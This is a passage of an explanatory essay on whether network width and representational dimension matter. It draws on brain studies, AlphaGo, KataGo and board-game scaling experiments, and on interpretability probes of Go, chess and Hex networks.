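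Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported a similar benefit in 2024. They compared many image networks as models of the visual cortex and found that those with a higher participation ratio tended to be better at predicting brain responses to new images in monkeys and people. These networks were also better at learning new categories. The results do not directly contradict those of Ansuini and colleagues, who measured intrinsic dimension and tested networks on the categories they had been trained to recognise. A layer whose activity spreads across many directions but has a low intrinsic dimension, like the one in VGG-16, could fit both findings.

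Neurons in the brain can also add dimensions by responding to combinations. Suppose an animal sees one of two pictures while doing one of two tasks, which makes four situations. If some neurons respond only to the picture and the rest only to the task, the activity patterns for the four situations form the corners of a flat parallelogram, even with a thousand neurons. As with the square whose opposite corners match, no flat boundary separates "picture A in task 1 or picture B in task 2" from the other two situations. A single neuron that responds only to picture A in task 1 adds the third dimension needed to separate them. Neuroscientists call this kind of response to combinations nonlinear mixed selectivity.

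In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues found many such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. They estimated the dimension from how many ways a linear readout could label the situations, essentially using Cover's count in reverse. The dimension was high when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made mistakes. This closely parallels the idea that more dimensions make new answers possible. However, the number of neurons was the same on correct and incorrect trials, so the difference came from how they responded.

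### Dimension and model size

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the larger of two Llama models used fewer dimensions than the smaller one on legal questions. One might expect the opposite if large representations give larger models new abilities. The smaller model has 8 billion parameters and layers 4,096 wide, and the larger has 70 billion parameters and layers 8,192 wide. For each subject, Anderson counted the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance in the last layer.

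| Subject | Prompts | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 | 274 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 | 501 |
| Science | 500 | 237 | 235 |
| Code | 164 | 115 | 92 |

Anderson calls the 45% drop in law "crystallization" and interprets it as a change in how the model reasons. But the dimension count uses the representation of the prompt's last token, before the model has written any of its answer, so it describes how the model represents the questions. A nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension for the same representations stayed at about 20–25 across subjects and model sizes.

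The number 501 also looks suspicious, because it appears in three of the eight results. Anderson made a similar count along each individual answer and reports the ratio between the two counts. This ratio implies a typical count of 51 for a single answer in the three results with 501 and in the smaller model's science results. A program would produce these numbers if it examined only the first 500 or 50 directions and they didn't reach 95% of the variance. If that happened, the dimension in mathematics may have changed a lot above that limit, and the true size of the drop in law is unknown. The paper also gives conflicting ratios for the smaller model in law, 9.82 in the results and about 1.1 in the discussion.

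Even an accurate count of this kind can fall without any loss of information. Suppose 500 directions each have a variance of 1, so it takes 475 of them to cover 95% of the total variance. If one direction's variance grows to 9,500, that direction alone covers 95% and the count falls to 1, although the other 499 directions haven't changed.

The study also reports no task accuracy for either model, so it can't show whether the drop in law accompanied better legal reasoning. Anderson acknowledges that comparing two model sizes can't distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual change, and that the subjects differ in the number, difficulty and format of their questions. The models also differ in depth and training, as well as width. The results are at best a hint that a model with wider layers doesn't necessarily use more dimensions.

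### A different "dimension" in grokking

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) studies grokking, the delayed jump from memorising the training examples to solving new ones. It reports that an "effective dimensionality" *D* rises from 0.90 to 1.20 when this jump occurs. *D* describes gradients, the corrections that training calculates for a network's weights, rather than the network's representations.

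Wang links the weights in an artificial graph unrelated to the network's layers. When a weight's correction is among the largest 10%, it passes 30% of the correction on to its neighbours in the graph, which may push some of them over the same threshold. The size of the cascade is the number of times a weight passes on part of its correction. The largest cascade grows in proportion to *N*^*D*, where *N* is the number of weights. Doubling *N* therefore makes the largest cascade about 1.9 times as large before the transition and 2.3 times as large afterwards. Finding *D* requires comparing networks of several sizes, so *D* cannot be a count of the directions that any one network uses.

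The networks had 81 to 2,001 parameters and learned XOR, the same problem as the square with matching opposite corners. XOR has only four examples, so Wang had to train and test on the same ones. He therefore calls the result an abrupt learning transition rather than grokking in the usual sense, though he says a companion study found the same pattern in a task with separate test examples. Even if the pattern holds generally, it is not evidence about high-dimensional representations.

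### From correlation to cause

Most of the evidence that dimension matters for performance is correlational, which makes it hard to interpret. Good performance may itself change the dimension. For example, a network that has learned to ignore the differences between photographs of cats will place them close together, which may lower the dimension of its last layer. Better data or more layers could also both improve performance and change the dimension.

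Researchers can test more directly whether dimension affects a network's performance by restricting the dimension of a layer. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) describes one method, in which a second network, called an autoencoder, compresses the activations of a 128-number layer into *k* numbers and reconstructs them. The reconstructions then replace the original activations. If the first network's accuracy stops improving once *k* reaches 10, about ten coordinates are enough for that task. A drop in accuracy at smaller values of *k* is harder to interpret, because poor reconstructions can disrupt a network for other reasons. Distorting the activations by the same amount without reducing their dimension would be a useful control. For language models, Cheng and colleagues propose removing layers, or limiting the dimension of different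 layers while the model processes text, to establish whether dimension matters for language processing.

Such an experiment shows what a finished network relies on, but a network trained with fewer dimensions might have learned a different solution. To test this possibility, researchers have to restrict the dimension from the start of training, as Godey and Artzi did with the output heads of language models.

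The same could be done in a Go network with 256 channels by inserting a step that reduces them to *k* channels and expands them again. With *k* = 32 and the same weights used at every point of the board, this adds only 16,384 weights, less than 3% of the number in an ordinary AlphaGo Zero layer. All information passing through that part of the network would have to go through this step, including what the shortcut connections normally carry past layers. If playing strength rose with *k* while training and search stayed the same, the extra dimensions would be the most likely cause. If 32 channels worked as well as 256, a wide representation would be unnecessary at that point in the network.

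## What AlphaGo's builders found when they changed the network

The closest published test of width in a Go program comes from the first AlphaGo paper. Silver and colleagues trained policy networks with 128, 192, 256 and 384 channels to predict moves from the same collection of human games. They changed the width of every layer but kept the number of layers at 13.

### Policy networks of different widths

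Each network played against the 192-channel network used in the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. In one set of games, both sides played the move their network ranked highest. In another, both used AlphaGo's search.

| Channels | Correct predictions on new positions | Games won without search | Games won with search | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
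| 192 | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |

The 384-channel network appears only in a plot of strength during training.

Without search, wider networks played better. The 256-channel network was about 220 Elo points stronger than the 128-channel one, but it also had about 6.8 million weights, compared with 1.8 million, so the gain may not be due to width alone. Going from 128 to 192 channels added about 100 points, and going from 192 to 256 added about 120. These gains show no sign of a threshold, but three widths are too few to rule one out.

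With search, the advantage nearly disappeared. The narrowest network did slightly better than the middle one, and the widest won only 55% of its games. Chance could explain much of the difference, since even over 400 games the score between two equal programs typically varies by 2.5 percentage points.

AlphaGo had limited time for each move, and it could expand its search tree only as fast as its processors could run the policy network. Wider networks were slower, with the 256-channel one taking 2.5 times as long per position as the 128-channel one. Any gain in accuracy therefore had to make up for a smaller search tree.

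An accurate network can still play badly with search if it is slow. To reach the paper's headline accuracy of 57.0%, the team ran the 256-channel network on every position in all eight rotations and reflections and averaged the outputs, which took 55.3 ms per position. This version won 69% of its games without search but only 5% with it.

Silver and colleagues also plotted AlphaGo's win rate against the accuracy of its policy network, using networks of all four widths at different stages of training. They concluded that, across all four widths, small improvements in accuracy led to large improvements in strength. The final results don't fit neatly on a single curve. One 192-channel network received only 12 of the usual 48 input planes and reached 54.7% accuracy, almost the same as the 128-channel network with all 48. Without search, the two were also similar in strength, with the wider network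 winning 30% of its games and the narrower one 36%. With search, the wider network won 34% and the narrower, faster one 53%. At similar accuracy, the extra width brought no visible benefit, although the difference in inputs makes the comparison imperfect.

Other results favour a wider network. Going from 192 to 256 channels raised accuracy by just 0.5 percentage points but the win rate without search by 17. Averaging over eight orientations raised the 256-channel network's accuracy more, by 1.1 points, but its win rate by only 2. Accuracy alone therefore understates the benefit of widening the network.

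The 36 missing planes contained facts that programmers had chosen to calculate in advance, such as how many empty points adjoin each group of stones and how many stones a move would capture. The 192-channel network's win rate fell from 50% to 30% without these planes, but only to 36% with the planes and a third fewer channels.

### What learning added

AlphaGo's networks predicted human moves far more accurately than earlier methods. Other research groups had reached 44.4% accuracy, and AlphaGo's own rollout policy, which adds up weighted scores for small patterns of stones, reached 24.2%. The comparison with the rollout policy isn't entirely fair, because the team designed it for speed (2 millionths of a second per move) and it uses information from only part of the board. Still, the gap suggests that the learned representations captured a great deal that a weighted sum of local patterns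 misses.

Further training improved the policy network without changing its size. After a day of games against earlier versions of itself, a copy of the network beat the original more than 80% of the time. That is a lead of at least 240 Elo points, slightly more than the gain from doubling the network's width.

Without search, this network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations for every move. An earlier network by four of AlphaGo's builders, trained only on human games, had won 11%. Self-play explains at most part of the improvement, because the AlphaGo network trained only on human games won 55% by itself against Pachi with 400,000 simulations per move.

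Yet AlphaGo played worse when the self-play network guided its search. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because human players consider a more varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best move.

### Networks and search in the first AlphaGo

The team also held a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with some parts removed.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
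| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts, without either neural network | 1,457 |
| Search with the policy and value networks, without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Search with the policy network and rollouts, without the value network | 2,416 |
| Complete program on one machine | 2,890 |

Crazy Stone, a search-based program and the strongest of the older programs in the tournament, had a rating of 1,929. AlphaGo's policy network alone was weaker than Crazy Stone, and so was AlphaGo's search without the networks. Removing the search lowered AlphaGo's rating by 1,373 points, and removing the networks lowered it by 1,433. Most of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs came from combining the two, so it makes little sense to credit either one with a fixed share.

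More hardware also made a large difference. With one graphics processor instead of eight, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,181. The networks were identical, so their representations were too. Spreading the search over many machines, with 176 graphics processors, raised the rating to 3,140.

Good networks let AlphaGo search far less than older programs. Against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

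### AlphaGo Zero's new design

Silver and colleagues compared network designs more carefully in the AlphaGo Zero paper. They trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero, then gave each network the same search and five seconds per move.

Two of the networks had AlphaGo Lee's plain 12-layer design, and two had AlphaGo Zero's residual design. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its result to its input, so the original information can pass unchanged to later blocks, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The team tried each design with separate policy and value networks, and with a single network that produced both outputs.

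The residual design improved AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. Width appears to have stayed at 256 channels, but depth rose from 12 layers to 39, which more than tripled the number of weights. We therefore can't tell how much of the first gain came from the residual design's shortcuts and how much from the added depth or weights. Still, the experiment shows that a large gain is possible without wider layers.

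The gain from combining the networks is even harder to explain by size. Two separate networks with 256 channels each together compute 512 numbers per board point at each layer. The combined network computes only 256, with about half as many weights, but it played much better. This is partly because running one network is faster than running two. Silver and colleagues thought the more important reason was that training on both tasks pushed the network towards a representation that served both. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting who would win.

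The training data also mattered. A network with the same residual design, trained on human games, predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network (54.3% compared with 49.0%). But AlphaGo Zero beat the player built on the human-trained network within its first 24 hours of training.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Without search during play, AlphaGo Zero's final Elo rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, a drop of 2,130 points. The Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although the formula is unreliable for such large gaps.

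| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |

The raw network's expected score against AlphaGo Lee was only about 2%, so its representations alone would probably not have beaten Lee Sedol. But it was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors.

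Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was also about 1,500 Elo points stronger than the first AlphaGo's policy network. The two ratings come from different tournaments, but the team used several shared programs to tie the second scale to the first. This is good evidence that the network itself improved greatly in two years. Its width grew only from 192 to 256 channels. In the 2016 experiment, the same increase added about 120 points without search, so most of the improvement must have come from depth, training and the other changes.

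Search contributed to those 1,500 points too. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which usually led to a much better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to propose the moves found by search. The improved network guided the next round of searches, which found still better moves. So although the raw network plays without searching, it learned from the results of a great many searches.

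Silver and colleagues report that "learning progressed smoothly throughout training". AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played better than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. This counts against a sudden leap in overall strength during training, but it isn't evidence for or against a critical width, because the network's width stayed the same. Particular skills could still arrive at very different times. The network learned ladders, a simple capturing sequence, surprisingly late.

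### Growing a Go network from 96 to 256 channels

KataGo, an open-source Go program, has results for a wider range of network sizes. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, started training KataGo with a small network and switched to a larger one three times. In the table, a rating of 0 is approximately the strength of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. The weight counts are approximate and cover the main body of each network.

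| Blocks of layers | Channels | Weights | Self-play games so far | Elo | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96 | 1 million | 0.4 million | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur |
| 10 | 128 | 3 million | 1.0 million | −850 | Strong professional |
| 15 | 192 | 10 million | 2.5 million | −329 | Superhuman |
| 20 | 256 | 24 million | 4.2 million | +76 | Superhuman |

The ratings rose by similar amounts at each step (426, 521 and 405 points), although the labels in the last column make the progress look like a series of leaps. Depth, width and training data increased together, so the table can't show how much width contributed.

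With a search of 1,600 positions per move, a network with 128 channels played at a strong professional level, and one with 192 channels played at a superhuman level. Professional strength at Go therefore does not require the 256 channels that AlphaGo Lee used.

Wu's method also tends to hide jumps, because the next larger network trained alongside the current one on the same data and took over only when it began to play better. Even so, one of the shorter test runs showed "a large jump in strength" when the network grew. That run used 600 simulations for every move, which left KataGo with fewer games to learn from. Wu suspects that the smaller network had fitted its early data too closely and never fully recovered. If so, the jump was a result of the smaller network's poor training, and better training might have prevented it. None of the other runs showed a similar jump.

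Again, some changes improved play without widening the network. Wu added steps that give some layers the average and maximum of certain channels over the whole board. Removing these steps lowered the rating by 176 points after about two days of training. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point, which helps training locate the network's errors on the board. Removing these extra targets lowered the rating by 190 points. The finished KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, with a network of about the same size and roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

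### Scaling laws for board games

Training hundreds of networks of different sizes on full-size Go takes too much computation, so researchers have turned to smaller games such as Hex. In Hex, players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, 2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each.

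Jones plotted the best rating any network reached for each amount of training computation. On every board, the curve starts flat at the level of random play, then climbs by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation until it levels off at perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the computation needed to rise above random play by 4, and the computation needed for perfect play by 7.

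The climb begins at a predictable threshold in computation. Curves fitted to results on small boards accurately forecast the results on larger ones.

Before the experiment, Jones had considered it an open question whether strength would show "spikes", which might mean that a model had achieved "some key insight". Strength changed smoothly with both computation and board size. The curve shows only the best of many networks at each point, so it could hide a jump in one of them, but individual training runs also followed roughly S-shaped curves. Jones warns that the smoothness might be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

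In the same experiment, an agent given ten times as much training computation could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search during play. This trade-off continued until the search had shrunk to a single position.

Jones varied width and depth together. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, came closer to isolating width. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. All the networks had the same number of layers, but their hidden layers ranged from 4 to 256 neurons wide. They repeated each training run six times with different random starts.

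In both games, an agent's expected score against another agent followed the formula

*E* = 1 / (1 + (*N*₂/*N*₁)^α),

where *N*₁ is the number of parameters in the agent's own network, *N*₂ is the number in its opponent's, and α is 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. An agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent should therefore score about 65%, a lead of some 106 Elo points. The same rule applied to small and large networks alike, until the agents were close to perfect play and had little left to gain. There was no critical width.

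For a network with 3.8 times as many parameters, the formula gives a lead of about 205 points. AlphaGo's 256-channel network was larger than its 128-channel network by the same factor, and it led by a similar 220 points when both played without search. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the games are different and Neumann and Gros's agents used search.

The study also estimated how the best network size changes with the amount of training computation. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had far smaller networks than this trend would suggest. If the trend, which was found in two simple games, also holds for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind's programs might have benefited from larger networks.

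### A break in the wrong direction

Strength doesn't scale this smoothly in every game. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and Oware, a traditional African game in which players capture seeds. The agents' networks had three hidden layers, and the agents always searched 300 steps per move. As the layers got wider, strength rose steadily at first, then abruptly began to fall. Reaching perfect play doesn't explain the decline, because Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings.

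The largest networks were not the strongest, which broke the trend of strength increasing with size. In Oware, the larger networks became better at judging positions near the end of the game and worse at judging openings. The largest one first improved at judging openings, then lost some of that ability as training continued.

Neumann and Gros trace this to the rules. In both games, players keep removing pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions appear often in the training data but matter little, because a simple search can handle them. Larger networks have room to learn them, apparently at the expense of the openings. Go games usually end with the board full of stones, in a huge variety of positions, so this explanation gives no reason to expect the same break in Go.

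Neumann and Gros also tested a theory of scaling in which a network learns many separate skills, each of them suddenly, and improves smoothly overall because it learns them one after another. If the theory is right, a network of a given size should have a low error on the positions it has learned and a sharply higher error on rarer ones. In Connect Four, error instead rose gradually as positions became rarer. They point out that board positions may not correspond to separate skills, so networks may still learn individual skills suddenly.

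### Recent chess networks

The most recent comparisons of network size come from chess. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method, now runs on transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of its networks, BT4, which has 15 layers and represents each square with 1,024 numbers. BT4 reportedly plays at grandmaster level without search. The paper's own match, a 5–0 win against a player rated above 2100, is too small to confirm this, but a network that strong would rely on search during play much less than AlphaGo did.

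*UniMaia* (2026) compares three 15-layer Leela networks with widths of 512, 768 and 1,024, using each as the basis for a system that predicts and imitates human moves. Wider networks generally did better. The widest had the lowest loss, but the middle one had the best average score across the benchmarks and was better at matching human moves when used by itself. These results measure imitation rather than playing strength. The networks' file names suggest that the widest one trained for almost twice as many steps as the others.

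A larger network can also lose badly to a smaller one. The chess transformer in *CHSM8* (2026) won 158 of 200 games and drew 32 against ChessGPT-base, a language model with 13 times as many parameters. ChessGPT-base was trained on books and forum posts as well as games, so the difference in training may matter more than the difference in size.

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and test how well it plays when its move is taken from an intermediate layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a tournament between versions of a chess network that took their moves from different layers. Playing strength grew quickly over the early layers, hardly changed over a long stretch in the middle, and grew quickly again near the end.

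## Concepts found inside Go and chess networks

Researchers can learn little about what a program's network represents from how well it plays. They have to examine the network's activations, and DeepMind never released the networks of its Go programs. Evidence about what AlphaGo learned about Go therefore comes from its games and from open-source programs that use similar methods. The closest copy is Leela Zero, whose largest network has 40 blocks and 256 channels, like AlphaGo Zero's, and takes almost the same input. DeepMind's researchers have also examined their AlphaZero chess network.

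### What AlphaGo Zero's games suggest

Silver and colleagues used changes in AlphaGo Zero's play over three days of training to infer what it had learned. After 3 hours, it played greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence, and life and death (which groups of stones can avoid capture). After 70 hours, it could handle several connected fights at once. It also found corner sequences that professionals use, and later played new variations more often.

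The program used search in these games, so its play shows what the network and search could do together. A program can save a group by trying out moves, even if its network doesn't represent the group as being in danger.

Ladders, which AlphaGo Zero learned late, are among the first things people learn about Go. A ladder starts when a group has only one liberty, an empty point next to it. The defender extends the group to gain a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the group is back to one. These moves repeat diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge, where the attacker captures it. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape. The first few moves look the same either way, but the outcome may depend on a stone on the far side of the board.

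Ladders are hard for these networks because each layer combines only neighbouring points. In AlphaGo Zero's design, information can travel one point in the first layer and two more in each block. A network with five blocks can therefore carry it 11 points before the output layers, but opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. Adding channels would not increase this distance. The first AlphaGo avoided part of this problem because a separate program worked out ladders and gave the network the results as input.

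### How researchers probe for a concept

To look for a concept inside a network, researchers label thousands of positions by whether the concept is present and record a layer's activations for each. They then train a linear probe to predict the labels from the activations and test it on new positions.

Testing on new positions is essential because layers have so many dimensions. A layer of AlphaZero's chess network computes 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. By Cover's count, a flat boundary in that many dimensions can fit any yes-or-no labels on 16,384 chess positions, even random labels, if the layer's outputs for those positions are in general position. A perfect score on the training positions may therefore be no evidence that the layer represents the concept.

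Researchers use several controls to interpret a probe's score on new positions. They may train a probe on random labels, which should fail because there is nothing to learn. They may also train a probe on the raw board, which shows how easy the concept is to read before the network processes the position.

The most useful control for the claim about dimension is an untrained network with the same design and random weights. Its layers are just as wide, and their random nonlinear combinations of the input can already make some concepts easier to separate. If width alone let a probe detect a concept, the probe would do equally well on both networks, so any gap between them must come from training.

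A probe can score well on a concept even if the network doesn't use that concept to choose a move. The network may instead represent something else that usually occurs with the concept. To test whether the network uses the concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Go terms and territory

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, looked inside two Go networks for concepts that players have words for. They collected about 10,000 games with comments by volunteer reviewers and trained probes to predict from a position whether its comment contained each of 30 Go terms. They compared ELF OpenGo with a much weaker network that imitates human moves and plays like a good amateur.

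Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a position whose comment contains the term higher than one whose comment doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeated capture of single stones | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
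| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space surrounded by one player's stones | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Many of these scores are low partly because the comments are poor labels. Reviewers rarely mention an eye that both players can see, and they sometimes discuss things that never happened. When Tomlin and colleagues used simple rules to label cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board itself, the average scores rose to 0.96 and 0.98. Probes for these patterns worked best on early layers, while probes for the terms in the comments worked best on later ones.

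Go terms generally scored higher than control words, and higher in the trained imitation network than in an untrained copy. However, the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, more than most Go terms. The word probably appears in comments about particular kinds of position, so a high score for a word doesn't prove that the network represents its meaning.

The two networks' scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.97), so the presence of these concepts can't explain why ELF OpenGo is so much stronger. It may represent them more accurately, combine them better or have other concepts that nobody probed for.

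David Wu, KataGo's developer, found a more surprising concept in an early, fairly small network that he had trained only to predict the next move in human games. Some of its activations marked the areas that a Go player would expect each side to own at the end of the game, although the network was never trained on the winner or the score. Information about who controls an area evidently helps to predict where people will play.

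This may help explain why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from combining its policy and value networks, since learning to predict moves already produces much of what a network needs to judge who is ahead. It also suggests that a network doesn't have to be exceptionally wide to learn about territory. But Wu identified the feature by looking at pictures of the activations, so its accuracy is unknown.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

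In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a real DeepMind network with 20 blocks and 256 channels. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they probed for concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions with rules written by people. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they trained separate probes on every block at many stages of the network's training.

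They scored most numerical concepts by *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, *r*² started close to 0 and exceeded 0.75 by the tenth block after 64,000 training steps. Probes began to predict many concepts at about 32,000 of the million training steps, when AlphaZero's opening play also changed quickly. A second training run gave similar results. The network's width stayed the same throughout, so this rapid change is not evidence for or against a critical width.

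Some concepts developed over many blocks of the trained network. Information about threats became easier to read over the early blocks, partly because the effect of a distant bishop or rook takes several layers to cross the board. Whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move became steadily easier to read throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead even without search.

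Other concepts, including the difference in piece counts, were easiest to read in an early block and much harder later. The network may use them to calculate something else and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. If it discards them, it can reuse the space for later concepts. In that case, a network's width limits how many concepts it can hold at one stage, but not how many it can use in total.

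A penalty pushed the probes to use few activations, yet many still predicted their concepts accurately. A single chess concept therefore seems to need only a small part of the layer's 16,384 dimensions. We can't infer from this how narrow the network could be, because it has to represent many concepts at once.

Some concepts were hard to read from any block, particularly those about pawns. The penalty may be partly responsible, because the board usually has many pawns and a probe would have to use activations from many squares.

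A probe's errors can also reveal a real difference between programs. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation. The probe was too favourable to White in 12 of these positions, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such captures because its search will find them, but AlphaZero's network apparently does account for them.

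Such probes can find only concepts people have already defined, so later researchers used other methods to look for new chess concepts they could teach to grandmasters.

### Hex concepts at several network sizes

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested whether a network represents a concept and whether it can use that concept. They studied some of the Hex networks that Jones trained, mainly one with eight layers of 512 neurons. One of their nine concepts was the bridge, in which two pieces touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other and connects the pieces.

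As a control, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way. The shuffled boards contain the same information as the originals, but their shapes mean nothing in Hex. The difference in a probe's accuracy on real and shuffled boards shows how much the network's knowledge of Hex helps. To test whether the program could use a concept, the researchers set up positions in which it would lose unless it answered the opponent's attack correctly.

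By the end of training, the program represented all the useful connecting patterns and could use them to win. It was worse at recognising cells that can no longer affect the result, and in about 25% of the tests it played in those cells. Training rewarded winning regardless of speed, so it did little to discourage wasted moves.

The program passed the tests with search before its network could pass them alone, and its behaviour also started to improve before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search finds the concepts and training then builds them into the network. If the same happened in AlphaGo Zero, the concepts in its network can't explain its strength independently of search.

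Jones's Hex networks receive the board as a plain list, with no information about which cells touch. About halfway through training, the first layer began to give neighbouring cells similar sets of weights. Eventually, the nearest neighbours among these sets matched the real board almost exactly. This layer used 512 neurons to recover a flat grid, so its width is a poor guide to the complexity of what it represents.

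Lovering and colleagues repeated their analysis on three other networks, one with eight layers of 256 neurons, one with four layers of 512 and one with two layers of 1,024. The two- and four-layer networks also learned to use the connecting patterns, and they too represented immediate threats best in their final layers and long-term patterns best in earlier ones. These networks are at least as wide as the main one, so the results mainly show that such concepts don't require eight layers.

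The 256-neuron network is more relevant to the question about width. Playing first, it won 77% of its games against the strong Hex program MoHex, while the other three won 92%. But it had a higher overall rating than the two shallower networks, so the difference in strength isn't clear. Even this network has about three neurons for each of the board's 81 cells. Probing Jones's much narrower networks could show at what width each concept disappears.

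### Ladder breakers in Leela Zero

Interpretability researchers have traced how Leela Zero's 40-block, 256-channel network evaluates ladders. They made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. The network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without the breaker and 3% with it.

They then used activation patching. They ran the network on the position without the breaker, but replaced some of its activations with those from the position with the breaker. If the probability dropped as it would with a real breaker, those activations must carry the information that matters.

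Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five blocks produced 80% of the breaker's effect on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a drop in probability from about 40% to 6%. Patching the next most influential channel produced only 16%. The signal appeared almost as soon as information could have travelled from the breaker to the ladder.

Many other channels help to compute this concept, although it appears to need only one dimension per board point. The researchers identified 89 contributing channels in the first four blocks, which together reproduced only about 40% of channel 118's effect. Ladders that run in other directions have their own similar channels. A narrow network might not have enough room for this method, though it could learn a different one.

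Channel 118 also doesn't represent "ladder" as a person would understand it. It responded almost identically when the researchers moved a stone so that the board no longer had a ladder. It may only detect a stone further along the diagonal, with later layers computing whether that stone matters. The network was also much less accurate on ladders that had already run for an unusual number of moves, probably because strong players rarely play ladders out and the training data included few examples.

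In a more informal test, smaller and larger versions of Leela Zero judged ladders differently. In the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, the Go player xela gave seven of its networks one position where a ladder worked and another where a ladder breaker made it fail. The table shows the probability that each raw network gave to starting the ladder, and whether the program chose a good move after 2,000 simulations.

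| Blocks | Starts working ladder | Starts broken ladder | Good move, working | Good move, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (earlier) | 28% | 29% | No | Yes |
| 5 (later) | 54% | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 53% | 54% | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 50% | 47% | Yes | No |
| 15 | 88% | 93% | Yes | No |
| 20 | 78% | 82% | Yes | No |
| 40 | 97% | 3% | Yes | Yes |

Only the 40-block network distinguished the two positions without search. The later 5-block network and the 6-block network were equally likely to start either ladder, but search corrected them. The 10-, 15- and 20-block networks did worse on the broken ladder than these smaller, weaker networks, because they rated starting the ladder so highly, and the defender's escape so poorly, that the search hardly examined the escape.

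Two positions are too few to establish that the change between 20 and 40 blocks was a sudden gain in understanding, although it looks like one. Another player pointed out that the network might have learned only that a stone in that corner is good for the defender. xela also compared networks by depth, and the larger ones came from later in the project, so the test can't isolate the effect of width or even of depth.

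The larger networks still had blind spots. In a variation of the same position, a later Leela Zero network tried the defender's working escape only three times in 1.3 million simulations. KataGo's 15-block network needed only 252 simulations to handle the position, but KataGo receives information about ladders in its input, so its success doesn't mean the smaller network had learned the concept better.

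### Looking ahead without search

Even a raw network may calculate some continuations internally. The best evidence comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues. They studied a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero transformer that represents each of the 64 squares with 768 numbers and uses attention heads to move information between squares.

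They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller, weaker one did not. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move of a solution is the solver's second turn, after the opponent's reply.

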